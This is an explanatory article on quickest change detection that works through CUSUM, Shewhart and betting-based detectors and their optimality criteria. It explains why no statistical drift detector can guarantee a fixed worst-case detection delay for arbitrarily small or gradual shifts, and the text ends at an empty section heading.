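# Detection delay under gradual drift: why statistical drift detectors have no worst-case latency bound

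## What a drift detector does and how its speed is measured

A drift detector is a rule for deciding, one observation at a time, when to raise an alarm that the distribution behind a data stream has changed. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the first results to Shewhart and Page, who designed simple quality-control charts for spotting when a factory's production process had gone wrong. They also list later uses, such as detecting failed network links and the onset of epidemics. Companies that run machine-learning models now use the same tools to check whether a released model still works as it did in testing. In all of these uses, it matters how late the alarm can come.

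Suppose an operator runs a classifier, a program that assigns each incoming case to a class. After each prediction, the operator learns the true class and logs an error score equal to one minus the probability the classifier gave that class. The operator knows from long experience that the scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation σ of 0.10. Suppose also that the scores are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution.

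These are generous assumptions. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) study a similar real monitor, which reads a classifier's record of right and wrong predictions. They note that the method requires the true label for each case before the next prediction. The example also assumes that the classifier does not change after release. The classifier in their study kept learning, and it often adapted to the change before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. In 100 repetitions with a strict alarm threshold, the monitor detected none of the changes that raised the error rate by more than 0.24.

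### Drift, onset and delay

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift as a change over time in the distribution that produces the data. In the example, the data are the error scores. Detectors that track a classifier's errors form the largest family (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Learning under Concept Drift*), but they miss changes in the inputs that leave the errors unchanged. Hinder and colleagues therefore consider them unsuitable for monitoring in general.

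The onset is the first observation whose distribution differs from the original one. Drift is abrupt if the whole change happens at the onset, as when the mean score jumps from 0.40 to 0.50 between one prediction and the next. It is gradual if the change spreads over many observations, as when the mean rises by 0.0001 per prediction and takes a thousand predictions to reach 0.50. Hinder and colleagues use "gradual" only for a period in which the old and new distributions alternate with shifting probabilities, and call a smooth change "incremental". Both are gradual in the broad sense that matters for detection, because the early observations after the onset look almost like the old ones. The cause may be an accident, such as a failing sensor, or an adversary who chooses the drift, as in the network intrusions that Veeravalli and Banerjee list as an application.

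The shift size δ is the change in the mean divided by σ, because the same change stands out more when the scores are less noisy. With σ = 0.1, a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 has δ = 1, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.41 has δ = 0.1. With σ = 0.001, the rise to 0.41 would have δ = 10.

The detection delay is the number of observations from the onset of drift to the alarm. If the drift begins at observation 500 and the alarm comes at observation 560, the delay is 60. Some authors also count the onset observation, which adds one. A latency bound is a number, fixed in advance, that the delay never exceeds, or exceeds only with a stated probability. The probabilistic kind is weaker. An example is a bound of 50 observations that holds in 99 cases out of 100.

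### Why delay alone cannot rank detectors

A rule that alarms at every observation has no delay, but it is worthless. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate this with a detector that announces the change before it happens. Its delay is zero, but the announcement is a false alarm, meaning an alarm raised before any change.

Rules of this kind are used in practice, or at least seriously tested. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. One of the detectors was the population stability index, which is common in credit scoring and compares the histogram of a new batch with that of a fixed reference. At the standard industry threshold, it alarmed on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 cases, and on an average of 1.6 days with batches of 200. If a real drift had begun during the run with batches of 50, the index would have alarmed immediately,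 but the operator could not have distinguished that alarm from the false ones. Singh also tested maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based comparison, which had the opposite problem and hardly ever alarmed, even when there was drift.

So any statement about delay must also include a measure of false alarms, usually the mean time to false alarm, γ, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Quality engineers call it the average run length, and its inverse is the false-alarm rate. If the classifier makes one prediction a minute, a detector with γ = 1,440 raises a false alarm about once a day.

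Two detectors can be compared on speed only when their false-alarm rates are similar, which library defaults do not ensure. *What Changed?* (2026) therefore reports results for each detector twice, at its default setting and after calibration on drift-free streams until no false alarms occurred. This is a fair precaution, but the absence of false alarms on a limited number of streams shows only that γ is large, not how large it is.

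### How much evidence one observation carries

Suppose the operator has a definite change in mind, say from a mean of 0.40 to a mean of 0.50. Each new score is then somewhat more probable under one of the two distributions than under the other. The logarithm of that ratio of probabilities is the log-likelihood ratio. Writing f₀ for the old density and f₁ for the new one, it is

ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

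A positive value speaks for the change, a negative one against it, and the values of independent observations add up. For the Gaussian example, measure each score as its distance from the old mean in standard deviations, y = (x − 0.40)/0.10. The old density is then proportional to exp(−y²/2) and the new one to exp(−(y − δ)²/2), and the logarithm of their ratio is

ℓ = y²/2 − (y − δ)²/2 = δy − δ²/2.

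With δ = 1, a score of 0.55 has y = 1.5 and gives ℓ = 1, so it is about 2.7 times as probable under the new distribution as under the old one. A score of 0.45 lies halfway between the two means and gives ℓ = 0. A score of 0.40 gives ℓ = −0.5.

Single scores are mostly noise, and what matters over time is the average. Before the onset y averages zero, so ℓ averages −δ²/2. After it y averages δ, and ℓ averages δ² − δ²/2 = δ²/2. This second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution from the old:

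D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] dx, which equals δ²/2 for a Gaussian shift in the mean.

The divergence is the average evidence that one observation gives for the new distribution over the old. Whenever the two distributions differ, Gaussian or not, the log-likelihood ratio has a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) base their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, on this change of sign. In the example, the divergence is 0.5 for the rise to 0.50 and 0.005 for the rise to 0.41.

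### Three rules in operation

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest score. The operator sets limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the known mean, and the chart raises an alarm when a score falls outside them, here below 0.10 or above 0.70. While nothing has changed, a Gaussian score falls outside them with probability 0.0027. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control, uses this probability to derive a mean time to false alarm of 1/0.0027, or about 370 observations. Individual waits vary widely around this average, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the first hundred scores is about 24%.

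After a rise to 0.50, the upper limit is two standard deviations away and each score has a probability of about 0.023 of crossing it, so detection takes 44 observations on average. The chart uses only the current score, which makes it weak at detecting small shifts, but it is optimal in one sense when the aim is to catch a change at the first observation after it occurs.

Page's answer was to keep the past. His cumulative-sum detector, CUSUM, adds up the log-likelihood ratios, goes back to zero whenever the sum turns negative, and alarms when the sum reaches a threshold b:

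Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.

The reset is essential. Before the onset the evidence points on average against a change, and without the reset a long quiet period would pile up a debt that later evidence would first have to pay off. Quality engineers usually divide the whole recursion by δ, which turns it into

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k), with k = δ/2,

and an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The δ in this formula is the shift for which the operator tunes the chart, and the real one may well be different. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives k = 0.5 as a common default, aimed at a shift of one standard deviation. On a plain record of right and wrong answers the rule looks much the same: Minato and colleagues score a mistake as 1 and a correct answer as 0, then subtract the known error rate and a small tolerance that does the work of k.

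An example worked by hand shows how the detector works. The eight scores in the table are the fifth to twelfth values of a simulated series in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, converted to the scale of the error log. The sum starts at zero, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The true mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher from the fourth score on.

| Observation | Error score | y | y − 0.5 | C |
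|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.305 | −0.954 | −1.454 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.397 | −0.030 | −0.530 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.498 | −0.002 | 0 |
| 4 (onset) | 0.595 | 1.952 | 1.452 | 1.452 |
| 5 | 0.589 | 1.892 | 1.392 | 2.844 |
| 6 | 0.586 | 1.860 | 1.360 | 4.204 |
| 7 | 0.514 | 1.136 | 0.636 | 4.840 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 1.431 | 0.931 | 5.771 |

The alarm comes at the eighth score, so the detection delay is 4. No single score comes near 0.70, so a Shewhart chart raises no alarm, just as it raises none on the fifteen values of the original series.

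Detection delay depends so much on chance that it means little until it is averaged over many runs. Xie and colleagues plot CUSUM on a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the delay was 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have allowed faster detection but caused a false alarm at observation 112. Each observation after the change adds 0.005 units of evidence on average, or 0.3 units over 60 observations, so noise must have provided most of the rise to 2. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a series of the same design with a different detector, and the delay was around 500 observations.

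The textbook chapter gives such averages for both charts. Each is the average number of observations up to and including the alarm when the shift is present from the start, so it is one higher than the detection delay.

| Shift size δ | Shewhart chart, limits at 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

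The first row gives γ, and the two values are not quite equal. CUSUM has the longer time between false alarms and is still four times as fast at the two smaller shifts, so its advantage there is real. The Shewhart chart's small lead at δ = 3 is harder to judge, because it comes with more frequent false alarms. (CUSUM is also optimal in a precise sense, one that turns on what "worst case" means.)

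The two-window comparison checks a window of recent observations against a window of older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. It does not require specifying the new distribution in advance. STEPD, which Lu and colleagues describe, compares the error rate in the most recent window with the rate over the whole record, and the user chooses the size of the recent window. ADWIN, a popular related detector, searches for the best split between older and recent observations automatically.

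If both windows in the running example hold 50 scores, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(2/50) = 0.02, and a limit of three standard deviations triggers an alarm at a gap of 0.06. If the mean then jumps from 0.40 to 0.50, the expected average of the recent window after j new scores is 0.40 + 0.10 × j/50. The expected gap reaches 0.06 at the thirtieth new score, though noise can make the alarm earlier or later. If the mean rises only to 0.45, the expected gap is 0.05 even when the recent window is full of new scores, so an alarm occurs only if noise widens the gap to 0.06. A longer window would make this smaller shift easier to detect but would slow the response to large shifts.

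### The question of a deadline

Each of these rules has a setting that makes it faster but more prone to false alarms. Suppose the operator limits false alarms by requiring a γ of 100,000 observations, then sets a deadline of d = 50. Can any detector guarantee an alarm within d observations of the onset of any drift? The guarantee would have to cover not just the jump to 0.50 but also a rise to 0.41, a rise to 0.401, and a mean that takes a year to reach that level.

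## False alarms against delay, and what "worst case" means in detection theory

Detection theory gives the exact minimum worst-case delay when false alarms may come no more often than once in γ observations on average. For the jump from 0.40 to 0.50, that minimum is only about 20 observations at the operator's γ of 100,000. This is close to what the operator wants to know, but "worst case" is a technical term here and does not mean the worst drift on the operator's list of possible drifts.

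### Lorden's criterion and Pollak's

Even with γ fixed, a detector's average delay depends on when the drift begins and on the scores before it. If a CUSUM with a limit of 5 is at 4 when the drift begins, one or two high scores will trigger the alarm, but from zero, it must rise by the full 5. No rule is best for every onset. For example, a rule that ignores the data and always alarms at observation 100,000 has a γ of 100,000. If the drift begins at that observation, the rule has zero delay, which no serious detector can match.

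One alternative to the worst case is to average the delay over possible onsets. Albert Shiryaev did this in the early 1960s for an onset whose probability distribution the operator knows. Suppose that a drift has a fixed chance ρ of beginning at each observation until it begins, and let α be the permitted probability of a false alarm before then. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the smallest average delay is roughly log(1/α) divided by D + |log(1 − ρ)|, where D is the KL divergence and the logarithms are natural. The second term reflects the growing probability, as time passes, that a drift has begun. With ρ = 0.01 it is about 0.01 per observation, twice the value of D after a rise to 0.41. It also keeps the delay finite when the drift can't be detected from the scores, because a drift has begun with probability 99% by about observation 460, and a rule with α = 0.01 can alarm then. Such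 a rule works only if the operator already knows that a drift is coming.

Most operators know nothing of the kind. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its least favourable onset and least favourable past instead. Write τ for the observation at which the alarm comes, and Eₙ for an average over data whose drift begins at observation n. Lorden's measure is

WADD(τ) = supₙ ess sup Eₙ[ (τ − n)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁ ].

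The quantity (τ − n)⁺ is the delay, counted as zero if the alarm came before the onset. The conditional average is taken over everything that may happen from the onset on, given one particular record of earlier scores. The essential supremum is the largest this average can be over all earlier records, ignoring those of probability zero, and the outer supremum is over all onsets. Lorden's problem is to minimise WADD among all rules with E∞[τ] ≥ γ, where E∞ is the average when nothing ever changes.

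Moshe Pollak's criterion is milder:

CADD(τ) = supₙ Eₙ[ τ − n | τ ≥ n ].

This measure still uses the worst onset but averages over all pasts that have not yet triggered an alarm. It cannot exceed Lorden's measure, because an average over pasts is at most the value for the worst past.

Lorden's criterion uses the worst possible past even if that past is rare, so it may seem too pessimistic. Moustakides found an interpretation, summarised by Veeravalli and Banerjee, that makes the choice of criterion less arbitrary. In it, an adversary decides when the drift begins and wants the delay to be as long as possible. The resulting delay is Lorden's if the adversary can read the same error log as the operator, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only how the detector performs on average. Lorden's criterion is therefore appropriate for an intruder with access to the monitoring dashboard. When a sensor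 fails, the timing doesn't depend on the state of the chart, so nothing stricter than Pollak's criterion is needed.

### The best possible delay

Lorden, Moustakides and Tze Leung Lai worked out the answer between 1971 and 1998. For large γ, the smallest delay that any rule can achieve is approximately

log γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

under either criterion, and CUSUM achieves it. Lorden proved this for his own criterion in the limit of large γ. Moustakides then showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal for Lorden's problem, with no need for a limit. Lai proved the lower bound for Pollak's criterion too, and for dependent observations, where the long-run average evidence per observation takes the place of D.

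The logarithm comes from the way evidence multiplies probabilities. If a rule's mean time to false alarm is at least γ, then for any number m there is some moment n, before any alarm, when the chance of an alarm within the next m observations is at most m/γ if nothing changes. Otherwise the chance would be larger in every stretch of m observations, and false alarms would come sooner than once in γ observations on average. If the drift begins at n, any event in which the accumulated log-likelihood ratio stays below some value V is at most e^V times as probable as it would be without the drift. An alarm within m observations on less evidence than V therefore has a probability of at most e^V × m/γ, which is negligible as long as V is slightly below log γ and m is small compared with γ. An early alarm thus requires evidence of nearly log γ, and since evidence accumulates at an average rate of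 D per observation, that takes about log γ / D observations.

For the other half of the result, one has to show that CUSUM with a threshold of b = log γ raises false alarms rarely enough. The shortest route goes through a related detector, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which replaces CUSUM's search for the most suspicious starting point with a sum over all of them:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ), with R₀ = 0.

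Before any change, the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ averages one, so R grows by one per observation on average. If the procedure alarms when R reaches B, the average alarm time equals the average value of R at the alarm, which is at least B. CUSUM's statistic is the logarithm of the largest term in the same sum, so it cannot reach log B before R reaches B. A CUSUM with threshold b = log B therefore has a mean time to false alarm of at least e^b.

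This guarantee is cautious. For a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has a threshold of 5 on the log-likelihood scale. The guaranteed γ is therefore e⁵, or about 148, while the tabulated γ is 465. After the onset, the sum climbs at D per observation and needs about b/D = log γ / D observations to reach the threshold, which matches the lower bound. Shiryaev–Roberts has the same leading term, and some variants slightly beat CUSUM under Pollak's criterion. When false alarms are rare, the detectors' delays differ only by a constant number of observations, so choosing between them hardly affects whether a deadline is feasible.

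### Exact values for a shift of one standard deviation

An approximation for large γ leaves the operator guessing at γ = 1,000. If the monitor observes its signal continuously, exact formulas exist. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, review them for Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding up independent Gaussian scores. Before the change the signal has no trend, and afterwards it rises at a rate μ per unit of time. With one observation as the unit of time and σ as the unit of measurement, μ is the shift size δ. For a CUSUM with threshold h on the log-likelihood scale,

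E∞[T] = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and E₀[T] = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

The first is the mean time to false alarm. The second is the average delay in Lorden's worst case.

Both formulas come from the same calculation. Between 0 and h, the CUSUM statistic is a Brownian motion with variance μ² per observation and a trend of −μ²/2 before the onset and +μ²/2 after it. Let u(x) be the average time to the alarm from level x. After the onset, u satisfies (μ²/2)(u″ + u′) = −1, with u′(0) = 0 because the statistic resets at zero and u(h) = 0 because the alarm occurs at h. The solution at x = 0 is the second formula. Before the onset, the u′ term has the opposite sign, which gives the first formula.

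The two formulas differ in one essential respect. The time to false alarm grows exponentially in h, the delay only linearly. To use them, the operator picks γ, solves the first equation for h and puts the result into the second. For the jump from 0.40 to 0.50, where μ = 1, this gives:

| γ | Average time between false alarms at one prediction a minute | h | Average delay | log γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
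| 10³ | 17 hours | 6.23 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| 10⁵ | 69 days | 10.82 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| 10⁶ | 1.9 years | 13.12 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| 10⁹ | 1,900 years | 20.03 | 38.1 | 41.4 |

Reducing false alarms from one every 17 hours to one every 1,900 years adds 28 observations, or less than half an hour, to the delay. Each thousandfold increase in γ adds log(1,000) = 6.9 to the threshold and 13.8 observations to the delay. The ratio log γ / D overstates the delay by a constant of about 3.4 observations, which matters at γ = 1,000 but much less at 10⁹.

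Real scores arrive one at a time, so the formulas are only approximate for the error log, but they are close. At γ = 465, the value for the CUSUM chart with h = 5, they give a delay of 9.0, and the chart's average delay is also about 9.

Making false alarms rarer adds little detection delay when the shift is large and the operator knows its size in advance, but both conditions are necessary. The delay is multiplied by 2/μ², which grows without limit as the shift shrinks.

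### The past, and why the reset matters

The CUSUM statistic is never negative, and a higher starting value can only bring the alarm forward, so the worst past under Lorden's double supremum is any past that leaves the statistic at zero. Because CUSUM starts at zero, this is equivalent to the drift beginning at the first observation. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that the worst case is therefore easy to simulate without searching over onsets or pasts, and that Lorden's and Pollak's measures coincide for CUSUM.

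The worked example with eight scores was a worst case in this sense because the chart was at zero when the drift began. The delay was 4. If the chart had been at 2, the same scores would have raised it to 3.45, 4.84 and 6.20, and the alarm would have sounded at the sixth score, with a delay of 2.

All this depends on the reset, which keeps the sum from becoming increasingly negative during quiet periods. Without it, the sum would be near −5,000 after 10,000 quiet scores, and after a jump to 0.50 it would need about 10,000 more scores to return to zero. After a million quiet scores, it would need about a million. The delay is finite for any given past, but its supremum over all pasts is infinite, even though CUSUM detects the same large, known shift in about 20 observations.

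Some language-model agents use rules of this kind to decide when to retire a memory. Agents often store the result of a long chain of reasoning and reuse it when a similar question comes up, so if the underlying facts change, the memory keeps producing the old answer. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) analyses two published systems that score memories by counting votes, with no upper limit on the score. In ExpeL, a new memory starts with a score of 2, gains a point for each vote in favour, loses one for each vote against, and is deleted at zero. ACE flags a memory when its harmful uses equal or outnumber its helpful ones.

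A memory that is right 95% of the time gains 0.9 points per use on average, so after 10,000 uses it has about 9,000 points. If an edit to the facts then makes it wrong 75% of the time, it loses half a point per use on average and lasts about another 18,000 uses. If a milder edit raises the failure rate from 5% to only 25%, the memory still gains half a point per use, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its probability of never being retired is at least 0.89 under ExpeL's rule and 0.50 under ACE's. The false-alarm record still looks excellent, because a sound memory that starts with 2 points has only about a 0.3% chance of ever reaching zero, which makes the mean time to false alarm infinite.

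Zhou and colleagues tested this by editing facts in a knowledge base while language models answered questions over it. In 156 cases where a trusted memory had gone stale, they replayed the same verified outcomes through each rule. At the end of the stream, 50% of the stale memories were still in service under the ExpeL-style counter and 47% under the ACE-style counter, against 2% under a CUSUM built on likelihood ratios. With delays capped at 10,000 uses, the average was 4,069 uses for the ExpeL-style counter, 3,949 for the ACE-style counter and 67 for the CUSUM.

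Most of the gap appears to come from banked credit, although equal votes for success and failure also contribute because they weight the evidence poorly. A counter with equal votes and a limit on its credit needed between 3.7 and 6.1 times as many uses as the likelihood-ratio CUSUM at similar rates of false retirement. The unlimited counters needed about 60 times as many. The two comparisons are not perfectly matched, and the experiments tested the systems' retention rules with one vote per verified use rather than the full systems.

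### What the supremum leaves out

Lorden's measure is the supremum of the average delay over all onsets and pasts, so a single delay can be much longer than the measure. With γ = 100,000 and a jump to 0.50, the average is about 20 observations, but in the continuous model roughly one delay in a hundred exceeds 50. The probability of such long delays has to be calculated separately.

The measure also assumes a fixed distribution after the change. The density f₁ is part of both Eₙ and the definition of CUSUM, and neither supremum is taken over it. If the real change differs, CUSUM's optimality no longer applies, and the delay can grow faster than the logarithm of A, the mean time to false alarm. Zhou and colleagues show that every counter with a floor at zero is exactly a CUSUM for some particular change. For example, a suspicion score might rise by one for each failure and fall by one for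 each success, never going below zero. For a memory with a failure rate of 5%, this is the best detector of a jump to 95%. If the rate rises only to 25%, the score still falls on average, so an alarm requires an unlucky run of failures, just as a false alarm does. The delay then grows like A^0.373. The counter needs about 230 uses when A is near 160,000 and about 700 when A is near 3 million. A CUSUM that gives a failure seven times the weight of a success needs 41 and 54 uses, respectively.

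The operator faces the same problem if CUSUM is tuned to the jump to 0.50 with γ = 100,000 and the mean rises only to 0.41. The sum still falls on average, and the continuous model gives a mean delay of about 18,000 observations.

Lorden's generalised likelihood ratio rule handles the case where f₁ is unknown. It uses the combination of onset and shift that best fits the data, among all possible onsets and all shifts above a small minimum size, and alarms when the evidence for that combination is strong enough. The minimum size falls towards zero as γ grows. For every fixed shift θ, the worst-case delay approaches log γ / D_θ, where D_θ is the KL divergence for that shift. To first order, this is as fast as a CUSUM tuned to θ in advance. The rule has no simple recursion and has to be computed from all past data, though Lai later showed that a suitably long window is enough.

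This result gives a finite delay for a fixed θ as γ grows, and that delay depends on θ. The operator instead fixes γ and wants one number that holds for every θ. The result doesn't provide that number, because D_θ goes to zero as the shift shrinks, so the delays can have no upper limit even though each is finite.

Finally, the drift in Lorden's problem is abrupt, so evidence arrives at its full rate from the onset. Under gradual drift, no single f₁ describes the data. Lorden's supremum covers the worst moment for a given jump to occur, but it does not vary the size of the jump or the path to the new mean.

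### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

Everything so far has limited how often false alarms come. With γ = 10⁶ and one prediction a minute, the operator can expect a false alarm about every two years, and if the monitor runs long enough, one is certain. This is acceptable when an alarm means that somebody looks at a chart. It may not be when an alarm takes a product off the market. The operator may then prefer to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs:

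P∞(τ < ∞) ≤ α, for example with α = 0.05.

This stricter requirement changes what is possible even for a large and known shift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) studies the requirement through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair or worse if the claim is true. In that case, a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville shows that the chance of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm raised when wealth reaches 1/α therefore meets the requirement.

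The plain sum of log-likelihood ratios, without a reset, is the logarithm of such a wealth. With α = 0.05, its alarm threshold is only log 20, about 3.0, and the false-alarm guarantee holds however long the monitor runs. But it has the defect described above, because the wealth shrinks throughout the quiet period and the gambler must win it back after the change. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for monitors that know neither distribution and compare each new score with a fixed reference sample. If such a monitor places the same bet every round, and that bet loses money on average before the change, its expected delay grows at least in proportion to the length of the quiet period.

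Resetting the wealth to one whenever it falls lower would fix the delay but break the false-alarm guarantee, because each reset gives the gambler a fresh chance of a false alarm and the resets never end. Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial unit among infinitely many gamblers, one for each possible onset. The gambler for onset s receives a share of roughly 1/(s log² s) and keeps it in cash until observation s. The shares add up to one, so Ville's theorem still applies to the total. If the change occurs at s, that gambler's stake is still untouched and must grow by a factor of about (s log² s)/α to trigger the alarm, which requires log(1/α) + log s + 2 log log s units of evidence. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs, whereas with a single gambler it grew with the time itself.

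No detector can avoid this logarithm, not even one that its designer built with full knowledge of f₀ and f₁. The argument resembles the one behind the log γ law, except that a fixed budget now has to last forever. Consider the observations from t to 2t and cut them into windows of length d, which gives about t/d of them. A false alarm can fall in only one window, so the false-alarm probabilities of all the windows add up to at most α. At least one window must then have a probability of no more than αd/t. Let the shift occur at the start of that window. To be useful, the detector should alarm within the window with some decent probability q, although without the shift it would almost never alarm there. Only the d observations in the window can make the difference, and they carry dD units of evidence on average. Liu and colleagues turn this into the inequality

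dD ≥ q log( (t/d)/α ) − log 2,

where t/d counts whole windows.

For the jump to 0.50, D = 0.5. With α = 0.05, t = 10⁶ and windows of 20 observations, there are 50,000 windows, so at least one has a false-alarm probability of at most 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. Twenty observations supply 10 units of evidence on average, which multiplies a probability by about 22,000 and raises one in a million to about 2%. Noise will sometimes supply more, but the detector cannot reliably raise an alarm within 20 observations. A larger t would make the starting probability smaller and require a longer window.

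The last step converts the bound on windows into a bound on expected delay. By Markov's inequality, a detector with expected delay Δ must alarm fairly often within a small multiple of Δ observations, so a short average delay at every onset would imply short windows at every onset. For some onset between t and 2t, the expected delay is therefore at least (1 − α)²/(4D) × log(t/α), minus a correction of order log log t. The factor of about one quarter makes this a weak estimate of the actual delay, but the theorem establishes the rate of growth, which their detector matches.

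The measurements agree with this. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, an earlier betting monitor that learns its bets as it goes had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet observations. For shifts of one to two standard deviations, the new detector's delay grew by 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the quiet period became e (about 2.7) times longer. On a stream of photographs that turned blurred or noisy after 8,000 clean ones, with a reference sample of 1,000 images, the median delay was 51 for the new detector and 245 for the earlier monitor. The methods were about equally fast when the shift came at the start of the simulated streams, so a benchmark with only early shifts would not have shown the difference.

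Under a lifetime limit on false alarms, no fixed number bounds the expected delay over all onsets, even for the jump to 0.50, unless the monitor has a known end date. If it will make at most N observations, the Shiryaev–Roberts sum averages N at the end of a run with no change, and the probability that it has reached B by then is at most N/B. A CUSUM with threshold log(N/α) therefore keeps the probability of any false alarm during the run to at most α. For ten years at one prediction a minute, N is about 5.3 million, and with α = 0.05 the threshold is 18.5. The worst-case average delay for the jump to 0.50 is then about 35 observations.

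## Why small shifts need so many observations

A CUSUM tuned to the jump from 0.40 to 0.50 takes about 20 observations on average, well inside the operator's deadline of 50. But the deadline also has to cover the rises to 0.41 and 0.401, and no detector can meet it for those because 50 scores do not contain enough evidence of such small shifts.

### The fewest observations any detector needs

Suppose the operator wants an alarm within d observations of the onset, counting the onset observation itself, with probability at least β. A rule that always alarms would meet this requirement, so the operator also requires that the probability of an alarm in the same d observations be at most α < β if nothing has changed. Together, the two requirements set a minimum for d.

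1. Let the drift be abrupt and begin at observation n, with no alarm so far. Whether an alarm comes within the next d observations depends only on the scores before n and on the d scores in this window.
2. The scores before n have the same distribution whether or not a drift begins at n, so all the evidence of the drift is in the window.
3. After the onset, each score carries evidence of D on average, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. The evidence of independent scores adds up, so the window carries dD on average.
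4. Reducing the window to a yes-or-no answer, alarm or no alarm, cannot increase the average evidence.
5. The answer is "alarm" with probability at least β if there is a drift and at most α if there is none. The average evidence in such an answer is at least kl(β, α) = β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)], which is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities β and α.
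6. Therefore dD ≥ kl(β, α), and d ≥ kl(β, α)/D.

The fourth premise is the data-processing inequality. A rule that turns data into a decision can lose evidence but cannot create it. To prove this, let L be the total log-likelihood ratio of the window, and let b and a be the exact probabilities of an alarm with and without the drift. Multiplying the probability of any outcome under drift by e^(−L) gives its probability without drift. Among the runs with drift that end in an alarm, e^(−L) therefore averages a/b. An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so L averages at least log(b/a) over these runs. By the same reasoning, L averages at least log[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] over the runs with drift that end without an alarm. Weighting these two bounds by b and 1 − b and adding them shows that the overall average of L, which is dD, is at least kl(b, a).

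Take β = 0.95 and α = 0.001. An alarm then has to be 950 times as probable with the drift as without it, so the runs that end in an alarm must carry at least log 950 = 6.86 units of evidence on average. The runs that miss the deadline may carry evidence against the drift, but no more than 2.99 units on average. Overall, the window needs 0.95 × 6.86 − 0.05 × 2.99 = 6.36 units. For a Gaussian shift in the mean, D = δ²/2, and the minimum becomes

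d ≥ 12.7/δ².

| Shift size δ | Mean rises from 0.40 to | Smallest possible d | At one prediction a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 13 | 13 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1,270 | 21 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 127,000 | 88 days |
| 0.001 | 0.4001 | 12.7 million | 24 years |

No single deadline works for every shift, because a deadline of d observations is too short for any shift δ smaller than 3.57/√d. For example, a million observations are too few for a rise from 0.40 to 0.4003. For any given shift, some number of observations is enough, but the operator has to choose the deadline before knowing the shift's size.

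The square comes from the way noise averages out. Over d observations, a shift of δ adds dδ standard deviations to the sum of the scores, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation √d times that of a single score. The shift is therefore δ√d times as large as the noise, and a shift ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many observations to stand out equally well. For Gaussian scores, this ratio gives the exact minimum d, because the best possible decision on a fixed window compares the window's average with a limit. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.001, δ√d must be at least 1.64 + 3.09 = 4.74, so d ≥ 22.4/δ². The bound from the coin flips is too low by a factor of about 1.8 in this case, but it holds for any pair of distributions, given their divergence.

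A strict latency bound, one the delay never exceeds, is impossible even for the jump to 0.50, so a statistical detector can at best offer a probabilistic bound. Any run of Gaussian scores that can occur after the jump can also occur before it, even if rarely. If an alarm were certain within d observations of every onset, it would also be certain within d observations when nothing had changed, and the mean time to false alarm could be no longer than d.

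The operator stated the false-alarm requirement as γ = 100,000 and did not choose an α. The proof of the log γ law begins by converting γ into an α, using the fact that at some moment before any alarm, the chance of a false alarm in the next d observations is at most d/γ.

For d = 50 and γ = 100,000, this chance is at most 0.0005. Suppose the drift begins at that moment. By the exact Gaussian calculation, a 95% chance of meeting the deadline requires a δ of at least 0.70, or a rise to at least 0.47. The answer to the operator's question is no, because after a rise to 0.41, no detector has more than a 0.5% chance of raising the alarm in time.

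Detection takes longer when the operator knows the old distribution only roughly. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, show that if the operator knows only that the old distribution belongs to some family, the relevant divergence is the smallest one between the new distribution and any member of that family. For example, if the operator knows only that the old mean was no higher than 0.405, the rise to 0.41 counts as a shift of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and the minimum delay for large γ quadruples.

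### Average delays from one sigma to almost nothing

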